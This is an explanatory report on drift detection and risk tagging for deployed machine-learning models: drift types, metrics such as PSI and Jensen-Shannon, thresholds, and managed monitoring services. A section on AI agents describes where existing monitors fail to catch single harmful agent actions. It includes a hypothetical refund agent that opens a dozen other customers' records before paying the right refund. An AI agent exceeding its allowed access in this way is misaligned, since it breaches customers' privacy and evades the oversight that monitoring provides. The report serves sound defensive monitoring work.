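# Drift detection and risk tagging for deployed machine-learning models, and how far they extend to the actions of AI agents

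## What drift monitoring and risk tags are for

Drift monitoring means comparing the data that pass through a deployed machine-learning model with reference data, and raising an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Companies use it on models that score loan applications, forecast demand or filter spam. Many also give each model a risk tag, a label such as "low" or "high" that guides how staff and software treat the model. Drift monitoring began with models that make one prediction at a time. Companies now also deploy agents, which are language models that work on tasks by calling software tools, and they have to decide how far the older methods apply to them.

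### Why a tested model can fail later

Before release, developers test a model on examples they kept out of its training. A good score on those examples indicates how the model will perform in use only if the data in training, testing and use all follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case has the same relative frequency. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) states this assumption explicitly. It can hold at release and fail a month later, even if the model hasn't changed.

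A deployed model can become less accurate because the world has changed since its training data was collected. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that forecasts demand for vacation rentals from data collected before a global pandemic, which would be of little use during one. Fraudsters and spammers change their methods deliberately to evade the models that detect them. Sometimes only the data pipeline changes, as when an upstream team switches a field from feet to inches and the model still treats the values as feet.

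*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes "silent failures", in which a system stays available and returns technically valid answers while the quality of those answers falls. Ordinary software monitoring, which tracks response times and crashes, can miss these failures.

Newer generative systems add a further reason to keep measuring after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release mostly run in controlled settings, and that the same input can produce different outputs from such a system. A test therefore covers a small sample of what the system may do, under conditions that real users will not reproduce.

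For example, an online shop uses a model to score refund requests. The score is the estimated probability that a request is fraudulent, based on the type of item, its price, the age of the customer's account and the number of earlier refunds. Staff review the requests with the highest scores, and the shop pays the others automatically. The model did well in its tests.

### Drift in inputs, in outputs and in the relation between them

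Write X for the inputs of a model and Y for the correct answer. For the refund model, X is the set of facts about a request and Y is whether the request is in fact fraudulent. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and answer, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer for a given input. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning under Concept Drift* that a change in the joint distribution must come from P(X), P(Y|X) or both.

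**Data drift** is a change in P(X) between two points in time. A music service whose subscribers listen less in summer than in winter has data drift.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now calls for a different answer. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of tax law. When the law changes, the attributes that mark a taxpayer as compliant also change, even if every taxpayer behaves as before.

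**Prediction drift** is a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. A spam filter that sent 5% of mail to the junk folder last month and sends 15% there this month shows prediction drift. Prediction drift has no factor of its own in the formula because the output, f(X), is a function of the input. If the company doesn't change f, and f always gives the same output for the same input, the distribution of outputs can shift only if the distribution of inputs does. The inputs can also change without shifting the outputs.

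An example with invented figures for the refund model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the shop sells only electronics and clothing, and the model has correctly learned each category's fraud rate, so it scores every electronics request at 10% and every clothing request at 2%.

| | Electronics, share of requests | Fraud in electronics | Fraud in clothing | Average score from the model | Actual fraud rate |
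|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| After data drift | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| After concept drift | 20% | 10% | 6% | 3.6% | 6.8% |

In the second row, a holiday sale has brought in many more electronics requests. The inputs and outputs have both changed a lot, but the model is still right. In the third row, fraudsters have discovered that the shop rarely checks clothing. The inputs and outputs look the same as they did at the start, but the model now misses nearly half of the expected fraud. A monitor that compares only inputs and outputs would raise a false alarm during the sale and miss the change in fraud.

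The example is deliberately clear-cut, and data drift is not always harmless. Lu and colleagues note that a change in P(X) alone does not move the decision boundary, the line between one answer and the other. But a model is seldom equally accurate on every type of case. Webb and colleagues cite an argument that changes in P(X) also matter because accuracy on one type of case counts for more when that type becomes more frequent. If the refund model had been poor at judging electronics, the holiday sale would have lowered its overall accuracy with no change in P(Y|X). In practice, P(X) and P(Y|X) often change at the same time.

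Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, notes that there has been little consensus on terms. Hinder and colleagues list "virtual drift" as another name for data drift and "real drift" as another name for concept drift, while Naveed and colleagues call a change in the inputs "feature drift". More confusingly, Webb and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y). This report uses the narrower sense throughout, a change in P(Y|X).

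### Baseline, threshold, alarm

A drift monitor compares current data with a baseline. The baseline may be fixed, such as the data on which the shop trained its refund model, or moving, such as the previous week's data. A fixed baseline reveals slow change that adds up over a year, but it also sets off an alarm every December. With a moving baseline, the alarms stop once a new pattern has settled in, but a steady shift of half a point a week may never trigger one.

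Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes the rest of the procedure for one commercial service. The software computes the distribution of an input in the baseline and the distribution of its latest values. It then calculates the distance between them, called the drift metric, and notifies the user if that number exceeds a threshold. There are many formulas for the metric, and the crudest is a simple difference. If electronics made up 20% of requests in the baseline and 27% last week, the difference is 7 percentage points, and a threshold of 5 points produces an alarm.

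The user picks the threshold. A low threshold sets off alarms for ordinary week-to-week variation, and staff learn to ignore them, while a high one delays the alarm for a real change. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues report on said that practitioners still lack good ways to establish baselines and "deviation thresholds", among other things.

An alarm means that two sets of data differ, but it does not identify the cause, which determines the remedy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will cancel. If the monitoring screen shows a drop in recorded listening, people may really be listening less, in which case more of them are about to cancel and the model may need retraining. The same drop would appear if a step that joins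 two database tables had failed and filled the activity counts with zeros. Subscribers would then be no more likely to cancel than before, and the table may need repairing.

Counting the model's mistakes would be simpler, but it requires the correct answers, called ground truth, which tend to come late. Leest and colleagues list typical delays: fraud may be discovered only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback (a payment that the bank reverses), a lost subscriber only after a period of inactivity, and a loan default months after the lending decision. Similarly, the shop may not learn that a refund was fraudulent until the warehouse opens the returned parcel and finds a brick. If it refuses a refund request, it may never find out whether the customer was honest.

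Companies monitor drift because a model's inputs and outputs are available within the hour and the correct answers are not. They use changes in the inputs and outputs as a stand-in for errors they cannot yet count, though how well this works varies from case to case. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) treats an alarm as a false positive if the shift leaves the model's performance intact. By that standard, the holiday sale in the table would have produced a false positive.

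### Two kinds of risk tag

Drift metrics describe data, while risk tags label a model, an agent, a tool or a single action. The word "risk" has two meanings in these tags.

An **impact rating** is a label for how much harm an error could do. Usually a person assigns it in advance, based on what the model is for. *Model card FAQs* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, says customers are responsible for choosing a rating of low, medium, high or unknown, which they can record in a model's documentation. In its example, a mistake by a model that detects cyber attacks harms a business far more than a mistake by one that sorts email into categories.

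A **detected risk level** is a label, usually computed by a service, for how suspicious observed behavior looks. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a product that monitors sign-ins, provides one for agents. It establishes a baseline of an agent's normal activity, flags departures from it, such as a jump in sign-ins or an attempt to reach unfamiliar resources, and lists the agent with a risk level. An administrator can then confirm that an attacker has taken over the agent or dismiss the flag.

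A system's impact rating and its detected risk level vary independently, though they are easy to confuse because both may read "high" or "low" on a dashboard. Software that pays out money deserves a high impact rating even when its detected risk level is low. A model that sorts product photographs may have a low impact rating and still earn a high detected risk level if its account suddenly starts opening payroll files. Treating a low detected level as a sign that a system needs little oversight is a serious mistake, because the level shows only that nothing has looked unusual so far.

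The labels are also used at different times. Before a model is released, staff use an impact rating to decide how much testing it needs and who must approve it. A detected risk level helps determine whether to interrupt something that is already running. Drift can affect the detected level because such services look for departures from the baseline, among other signs. It doesn't affect the impact rating, which changes when the company puts the model to a new use.

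### From predictions to actions

The shop later deploys a refund agent, a language model that can use tools to look up orders, issue refunds and email customers. It works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step until it marks the task as finished.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and finds a $40 lamp, delivered three days ago. It refunds $40 to the customer's card, then emails a confirmation. The lookup, the refund and the email are each an **action**, which is one tool call with its arguments (the order number, the amount, the recipient) and its effect on the world. A **trace** is the ordered record of the steps in one session. If over some weeks the agent starts issuing larger refunds, or issuing them before looking up the order, its behavior shows **action drift**, a change in which tools an agent calls,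 in what order or with what arguments.

The old monitor can't easily be applied to an agent's actions, for several reasons. The refund model judges each request separately, and its worst single error is one request wrongly paid, but the agent's steps depend on one another. If the agent matches the customer's message to the wrong order at the start, the refund will be correct for that order, the email will be polite and consistent, and the whole session will look sound. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes this pattern, in which an early mistake carries into later steps and each step adds apparent support for it.

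A correct final result can also be misleading. Naveed and colleagues warn that monitoring only an agent's last response may conceal "a correct answer reached through an unsafe action". For example, the refund agent might open the records of a dozen other customers before paying the right customer the right amount, and only the trace would show that it had done so.

An agent's input distribution is also harder to define. Requests reach the refund model from outside, and its scores do not change the request it is scoring, but what the agent reads at its third step depends on the tool it called at its second. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) distinguishes the behavioral drift of agents from older forms of drift because it emerges from an agent's continuing interaction with its surroundings. There is also not always a single correct Y to wait for, since two quite different sequences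 of actions may both settle a complaint properly, and the same agent may take one today and the other tomorrow.

A drift metric compares one large group of cases with another, so a single case barely affects it. If the refund agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a week and one of them sends $5,000 to a stranger, that call changes any tool's share of the total by at most 0.01 percentage points. This insensitivity is useful for a model that makes thousands of similar small predictions, because it reduces the number of alarms, but it is a problem for monitoring an agent, which can do serious damage with one call.

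Existing practice does not settle what to do about this. Rao and colleagues write that tools for automated monitoring of traditional machine learning cover only a small part of what more advanced systems require. US bank regulators have long required banks to manage the risks of their models. In April 2026 they issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak.

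Companies want to use their existing monitors, which were designed for large numbers of similar predictions, on sequences of actions, any one of which may do harm. Whether this can work depends on how much a harmful sequence differs from the agent's normal activity in ways a metric or tag can detect, and on whether anyone notices before the money is lost.

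## Choosing a drift metric and a threshold

The common drift metrics run on different scales, so a threshold that suits one can be useless for another. Suppose the shop with the refund model sorts refund amounts into three bins: up to $25, from $25 to $100, and above $100. In the baseline, these bins hold 50%, 30% and 20% of requests. Last week they held 40%, 30% and 30%.

In the formulas below, bᵢ is the share of baseline data in bin i, and cᵢ is the share of current data in that bin. Σ means a sum over all bins, and ln is the natural logarithm.

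### Metrics that compare shares

The population stability index (PSI) is the usual metric in banking:

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ) ln(cᵢ / bᵢ)

Small refunds contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, medium refunds contribute nothing, and large refunds contribute 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Small and large refunds both moved by 10 percentage points, but large refunds contribute nearly twice as much because 10 points is a bigger relative change for a bin that started at 20% than for one that started at 50%.

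Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, mᵢ = (bᵢ + cᵢ) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the refunds is 0.0078 nats using natural logarithms, or 0.011 bits using base 2. Its maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For small shifts it is about one eighth of the PSI. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) derives approximations for both metrics that imply this ratio. Some software instead returns the square root, here 0.088, which is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. A threshold chosen for one will not work for the other.

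L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single bin:

L∞ = max |cᵢ − bᵢ|

The L-infinity distance here is 0.10. It is the easiest of the metrics to explain to a manager, and it works well for a feature with a handful of categories but badly for one with thousands. If a shop replaced 1,000 product codes, each accounting for 0.1% of sales, with 1,000 new ones, the distance would be only 0.001, even though the whole catalog had changed.

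The chi-squared test takes the number of current records, n, into account:

χ² = n Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ)² / bᵢ

Software converts χ² into a p-value, the probability of a value at least this large if the current data still came from the baseline distribution. For the refunds, χ² is 0.07 × n, so the p-value depends only on n, the number of requests that came in. This version of the test assumes the baseline shares are known exactly, so a two-sample version should replace it when the baseline is itself a modest sample.

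### Metrics that use the order of values

All four metrics suit categories and also work on numbers sorted into bins. But they ignore the order of the bins, an objection Tom (2022) raises against PSI in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. Suppose four price bins each hold 25% of orders. The PSI is the same whether 10 percentage points of orders move from the cheapest bin to the next cheapest or to the most expensive.

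The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test and Wasserstein distance do respect order. Both start from the cumulative distribution, the share of values at or below x, written F(x) for the baseline and G(x) for the current data. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max |G(x) − F(x)|

In the example, the share of refunds up to $25 fell from 50% to 40% and the share up to $100 fell from 80% to 70%, so D is 0.10. Analysts normally run the test on raw values, so they don't have to choose bins, and get a p-value that depends on D and the sample sizes. The test doesn't suit unordered categories. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of how a customer applied for credit (in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call), where any order would be arbitrary. The usual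 p-value is also invalid for binned numbers, because it then depends on the baseline distribution.

Wasserstein distance is the whole area between the curves:

W = ∫ |G(x) − F(x)| dx

Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If typical refunds in the three bins are $15, $50 and $200, the distance is 0.10 × $35 + 0.10 × $150 = $18.50. If large refunds were typically $2,000, it would be $198.50, while the other metrics in this section would not change. Wasserstein distance is therefore a good choice when the size of the values matters, as it does with money. However, a few extreme values can dominate it, and a threshold in dollars can't be used for a feature measured in days. Dividing the distance by the baseline's standard deviation makes features roughly comparable.

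### Bins and empty bins

The choice of bins can hide a shift or create one. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes dividing a numerical feature's range into equal intervals. If refunds run up to $5,000, ten equal intervals are each $500 wide, and nearly every request falls into the first, so the shift from small to large refunds doesn't show up. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting anomalies in ship traffic, instead uses up to ten bins that each hold about the same number of baseline records. This keeps the detail where most of the data lie but makes the top bin very wide.

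More bins also add noise. Even when nothing has changed, PSI measured against a fixed baseline averages roughly (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bins and n is the number of current records. With 50 records, that is 0.04 for three bins and 0.18 for ten.

Current values may also fall outside the baseline's range or be missing. DataRobot's *Data Drift tab*, a manual page for a commercial monitoring product, lists 13 bins for a numerical feature: ten for the range of the training data, one each for values above and below it, and one for missing values. For a categorical feature, the product keeps the 25 most frequent categories, pools the rest, and adds a bin for categories that never appeared in training. A sudden rise in missing values or unseen categories often means a broken data pipeline, so bins for them are useful even when the drift metric doesn't require binning.

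When a bin is empty in only one of the two samples, the PSI formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero, and du Pisanie and colleagues note that the result is infinite. Implementations avoid this in different ways, and the choice affects the PSI. *Harbormaster* replaces every share below 0.000001 with that value. Suppose a bin held 2% of the baseline but none of this week's requests. The bin alone would add 0.20 to the PSI with that floor, compared with 0.06 with a floor of 0.001. Empty bins are common in small samples. With 50 requests and no drift, a 2% bin stays empty 36% of the time.

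Jensen-Shannon divergence has no such problem, because the average mᵢ is above zero whenever either share is. The same empty bin adds 0.007 nats. Ba recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence as the default where some categories are small. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise warns that one rare bin can dominate a PSI and set off a false alarm. But it considers the upper limit on Jensen-Shannon divergence a drawback, because it makes the metric less sensitive to large shifts.

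### The same shift under different thresholds

The usual cut-offs for PSI are 0.1 and 0.25. A value below 0.1 requires no action, one between the two warrants an investigation, and one above 0.25 may require a new model. DataRobot's default threshold is 0.15. Google Cloud's *Monitor features* gives a default of 0.3 for Feature Store, a service that stores model inputs. That default applies to L-infinity distance for categorical features and to Jensen-Shannon divergence for numerical ones. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* sets thresholds of 0.001 for categorical features and 0.002 for numerical ones.

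| Metric | Value for the refund shift | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.1 (lower customary cut-off) | No |
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.25 (upper customary cut-off) | No |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0078 | 0.3 (Feature Store default) | No |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0078 | 0.002 (sample code) | Yes |
| L-infinity | 0.10 | 0.3 (Feature Store default) | No |
| L-infinity | 0.10 | 0.001 (sample code) | Yes |

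The share of large refunds has risen by half, but whether this triggers an alert depends on which page the engineer copied the threshold from. The thresholds in sample code are mainly placeholders, and few companies would want an alert whenever a category's share moves by a tenth of a percentage point. The default of 0.3, by contrast, is too high for Jensen-Shannon divergence. If large refunds rose from 20% to 70% of all requests and small ones fell from 50% to 10%, the divergence would be 0.15 nats, only half the threshold. The PSI for that change would be 1.3, more than five times the conventional threshold for replacing the model.

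The PSI cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 correspond to Jensen-Shannon values of about 0.0125 and 0.03 under the one-eighth rule. A team that switches metrics but keeps its old threshold will therefore make its monitor many times more or less sensitive. Product teams also find it hard to judge what a given divergence threshold means, according to Fast Forward Labs' *two approaches for data validation in ml production* (2019).

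### Where the PSI cut-offs came from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name PSI and both cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. The formula is older, and statisticians call it the Jeffreys divergence. Lewis presented the cut-offs in an example and did not derive them from a false-alarm rate or from the size of shift that would damage a model. Banks still adopted them, partly because many regulators require a bank's current customers to resemble those in the data used to build its models.

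Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, a doctoral dissertation, objected that people used these benchmarks without reference to error rates, and worked out how PSI behaves when nothing has changed. Ba restates the result, which Yurdakul later published with Joshua Naranjo. If both samples come from the same distribution, PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m) follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the two sample sizes. A threshold with a known false alarm rate is therefore

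PSI threshold = (1/n + 1/m) × χ² critical value

For ten bins and a 5% false alarm rate, the critical value is 16.9. The threshold is then 0.338 when both samples have 100 records and 0.034 when both have 1,000. The customary threshold of 0.1 is therefore too low for the smaller samples and about three times too high for the larger ones. Ba would keep the old bands as labels but not use them as decision rules.

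### The effect of sample size

With 50 requests, the chi-squared statistic for the refund shift is 0.07 × 50 = 3.5, which gives p = 0.17. A gap this large would occur by chance about one week in six. With 1,000 requests, the statistic is 70 and p is below 10⁻¹⁵, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The PSI is the same in both cases because the shares are the same.

When the sample is small, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has shifted. If the shift is real and the shop sees 50 requests a week, a test at the 5% level will detect it only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 80%, which Ba treats as the minimum for drawing any conclusion from the absence of an alarm, takes about 140 requests.

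Fixed cut-offs do worst on small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With 50 records, ten equal bins and no shift at all, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the datasets, so a bank that followed the custom of rebuilding at 0.25 would have rebuilt a sound model about one time in four. Samples this small occur in practice, since some South African banks publish figures for loan portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers. Potgieter and colleagues also found that with 500 records and a true PSI of 0.1, the measured value almost never reached 0.25, which they count as a failure to detect a moderate shift. This is a weaker objection, because the true value is below 0.25 and a large sample measures it accurately.

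*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports the same kind of check on a public dataset about adults' incomes, with a batch drawn each day for 30 days from unchanged data. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 12 days at 150, on fewer than two at 200, and on none at 300 or more.

Very large samples create the reverse problem for significance tests. Du Pisanie and colleagues take a baseline in which 50% of clients are men and a later sample of 100,000 in which 50.5% are. The KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change (p = 0.0015), though the PSI is 0.0001 and hardly any practitioner would care about the difference. In a less extreme example from Ba, balance inquiries to a banking chatbot rose from 25% to 33% of 5,000 weekly questions. The PSI was 0.036, and the test decisively rejected the hypothesis of no change. Ba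 calls the customary cut-offs misleading because they don't flag this shift, yet also describes the shift as small and no emergency.

A p-value indicates whether the data changed, and a metric such as PSI estimates by how much. An alarm should usually require both. *Harbormaster* combines them by counting a feature as drifted if PSI is at least 0.25, or if PSI is at least 0.1 and the KS test gives p below 0.05. The rule uses the old cut-offs, though a team can set its own, and its first condition has no protection against small samples.

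In the test by Potgieter and colleagues, the user first sets the largest tolerable change in any bin, and the test then checks whether the data show a larger one. If the shop tolerates a change of 5 points, the chi-squared statistic for 1,000 requests must exceed about 40, instead of the usual 6, to count as a material shift at the 5% level. The refund shift has a statistic of 70, so it counts. With a tolerance of 10 points, the limit would be above 100 and the monitor would not flag the shift.

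This is the more sensible question for most monitoring, but the recommended default tolerance partly undoes the benefit because it shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, it is about 15 borrowers per category, or 0.15 percentage points. A tolerance based on business needs, such as 5 percentage points, doesn't shrink in this way.

### Many features and many weeks

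When there is no drift, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If a model has 50 features and the tests on them are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Real features tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure, but the average number of false alarms stays at 2.5 a week regardless of the correlation. Repeating a test over time also makes a false alarm more likely. Ba calculates that a single feature tested every week at 5% has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

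The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 50 features, each needs a p-value below 0.001 to be flagged. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real shifts harder to detect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one within its limit (0.05 × k/50 for the k-th), and flags that feature and every one before it. If the tests are independent, this limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features to 5%. In an example from Ba, the sixth-smallest p-value is 0.002, below its limit of 0.006. The seventh is 0.008, above its limit of 0.007, and the later ones also exceed their limits. The procedure therefore flags six features, where Bonferroni would flag five.

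Sequential tests deal with repetition over time. The simplest approach, alpha spending, fixes a total false alarm rate for the year and divides it among the weeks. With 5% for 52 weeks, each weekly test gets about 0.1%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead carries evidence forward from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

Here dₜ is this week's drift metric, k is an allowance set somewhat above its normal level, and the chart raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a limit h. Suppose a feature's PSI is normally about 0.01, k is 0.02 and h is 0.05. If the PSI settles at 0.035, the sum grows by 0.015 a week and the alarm comes in the fourth week, although the PSI never came near 0.1. A CUSUM chart therefore suits small shifts that last, but not sudden jumps that need attention the same day. An exponentially weighted moving average works similarly but gives older weeks steadily less weight.

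All these calculations assume that the records are independent. A thousand refund requests from 300 customers carry less information than a thousand from different customers, so the actual false-alarm rate is higher than the nominal one.

### Changes in how features go together

A monitor that tests each feature separately can miss a complete change in how the features combine. Suppose the shop tracks whether an account is new and whether a refund exceeds $50.

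| | Baseline | Current |
|---|---|---|
| New account, refund above $50 | 25% | 45% |
| New account, refund up to $50 | 25% | 5% |
| Old account, refund above $50 | 25% | 5% |
| Old account, refund up to $50 | 25% | 45% |

Half of all accounts are new in both periods, and half of all refunds exceed $50 in both, so every drift metric computed on either feature alone is exactly zero. But large refunds now go almost entirely to new accounts, which a fraud team would want to know. PSI computed over the four combinations of account age and refund size is 0.88.

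Checking pairs of features catches this case. Robust Intelligence, which makes software for testing models, has a test that measures the mutual information of each pair. This is zero when the two features are independent and rises the more one reveals about the other. The test fails if the value changes by more than a set amount. In the table, mutual information rises from 0 to 0.37 nats. But 50 features form 1,225 pairs, which makes the multiple-testing problem worse, and some changes show up only in combinations of three or more features. Binning all 50 features jointly is impractical, since ten bins for each would make 10⁵⁰ cells.

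Multivariate tests compare whole records. In a classifier test, a second model classifies records as baseline or current. If it does no better than guessing on records it has not seen, the test has found no difference. Its performance is often reported as an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The result can depend on the classifier. A decision tree would find the pattern in the table's two features, but a plain logistic regression would score 0.5 because it only adds up the separate effects of each feature.

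Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no second model. It uses a similarity function k(x, y), called a kernel, and asks whether records resemble others from their own period more than records from the other period:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are baseline records, and y and y′ are current ones. To get a p-value, software repeatedly shuffles the "baseline" and "current" labels and counts how often the shuffled data produce a value at least as large as the original. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) directly estimates the squared difference between the two distributions, and its p-value comes from the same shuffling procedure.

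Singh compared these methods with single-feature ones by gradually raising the ages in the dataset, using 200 records a day. The table shows the share of days in the drift period on which each method raised an alarm.

| Method | Ages raised by 5 years | Ages raised by 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier test | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% |

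The multivariate tests did worse, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because the shift affected only one of the 14 features and the other 13 diluted it. Singh also used default kernels and a logistic regression. The false alarm counts should be treated with more caution. A single daily test at the 5% level should produce an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the KS test averaged no more than 0.4 at any batch size. Singh does not explain how the 14 features are combined into one daily alarm, and reports in the text that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, although the tables give identical counts with and without it. The collapse of PSI on small batches agrees with theory and with the findings of Potgieter and colleagues, but the ranking of the other methods needs confirmation from other studies.

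Text and images have no natural features to bin, so teams usually convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar numbers. A team can run MMD or a classifier test on the embeddings, or apply simple metrics to each coordinate. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) applies PSI and the KS test to the raw data and to features that a network has learned from them. For text, DataRobot has a cruder method, which compares how many records contain each of the 1,000 most frequent words in the training data. With word counts, staff can see which words have become more or less common. An alarm on embeddings is harder to trace to a cause, and an update to the network that computes them will look like drift in the data.

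### Setting a threshold from historical data

A company with a year or two of logged data can replace the usual cut-offs with thresholds that fit its own traffic. The following procedure uses the refund shop as an example, with 104 weeks of history and 50 features.

1. Decide what shift would matter, in plain units, such as a change of 5 percentage points in any bin of refund amounts. This is a business decision, and later evidence about whether such shifts make the model worse should revise it.

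2. Fix the metric, the bins and the length of the window. Merge bins until each can expect at least five records per window, the rule of thumb that Ba cites for the chi-squared approximation.

3. Find out how much of the metric is pure sampling noise. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a recipe that works for any metric on binned data: draw a random sample of the usual window size from the baseline shares, compute the metric, repeat this many times, and take the value that only 5% of the results exceed. For PSI on the three refund bins this comes to about 0.12 with 50 requests and 0.006 with 1,000. A threshold below this level will mostly report noise.

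4. Compute the metric for every past week, exactly as the monitor will. Leave out weeks with known incidents. The results will usually vary more than the simulated ones, because real traffic has paydays, promotions and holidays. If December stands out every year, compare it with the previous December.

5. Choose how many false alarms a year the staff can investigate, and read off the threshold. If the budget is two a year, four of the 104 weeks may exceed it, so it belongs between the fourth- and fifth-highest values. To cover all 50 features at once, divide each feature's weekly value by that feature's median over the two years, keep only the largest ratio for each week, and rank those. This holds the whole dashboard to two alarms a year even if the features are correlated. Four weeks are a thin basis for an estimate, so the real rate may well be one a year or four.

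6. Test the threshold on shifts of known size. Take ordinary past weeks, move 5 points from the small-refund bin to the large one, and count how often the alarm goes off. If it does so in fewer than 80% of them, use a longer window or accept more false alarms. Then run it on the incidents left out in step 4.

7. Repeat the procedure whenever the window, the bins, the baseline or the volume of traffic changes. If the shop moves from weekly to daily checks, each window has about a seventh of the records, the noise in PSI is about seven times as large, and the old threshold will go off constantly.

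## Setting up drift monitoring in a managed service

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer a service that computes drift metrics on a schedule and sends an alert when a metric crosses its threshold. The setup is much the same in all three. A team records the model's requests and responses, builds a baseline, chooses signals and thresholds, schedules the jobs, and decides who gets the results.

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor is the easiest managed service to examine closely, because Nigenda and colleagues, who built it, published its design and some tests. AWS closed it to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. The steps also apply to the open-source tools that AWS now recommends instead.

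### Capturing requests and responses

A deployed model usually sits behind an endpoint, an address where other software sends requests and receives predictions. The first step is to switch on data capture there. AWS's *DataCaptureConfig* lets a team record inputs, outputs or both, and set the percentage of requests to keep. AWS recommends a lower percentage for busy endpoints. The refund shop, with 1,000 requests a week, should keep them all, because a 10% sample would leave only 100, too few to reliably detect the shift in refund amounts described earlier.

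The endpoint writes each request and response to its own disk, and a background process copies them to Amazon's file storage, in one folder per hour. Nigenda and colleagues found that processor and memory use differed by less than 1% between endpoints with and without capture, on several types of machine. Capture stops when the disk gets too full, to avoid slowing down predictions. AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* recommends keeping disk use below 75%. Otherwise, a surge in traffic could fill the disk and leave a gap in the records when the inputs are most unusual.

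Captured data often need processing before analysis, because some customers send compressed requests or raw values that the model's own code converts later. Nigenda and colleagues added hooks, which are short scripts that run before or after the analysis. They report that almost half of customers use these hooks.

Each request also needs an identifier if the team wants to match it with the correct answer later. SageMaker users add their own. Azure can generate one, but its data collector may assign the same identifier to requests that arrive close together, in which case the team must add a position number to each. Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* recommends logging an identifier from the application instead.

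Google's newer version, Model Monitoring v2, can read endpoint logs, files, and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. To monitor a model that runs elsewhere, the team registers a placeholder for it and points the monitor at the model's data. Feature attribution isn't available for these models, according to Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring*. Azure also accepts outside models, but the team has to collect the data and write a component that converts it into a table.

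### Building a baseline

In SageMaker, a baseline job reads a dataset and writes two files. AWS's *Create a Baseline* describes the training data as usually a good choice for this dataset, provided its features match those in live requests in number and order.

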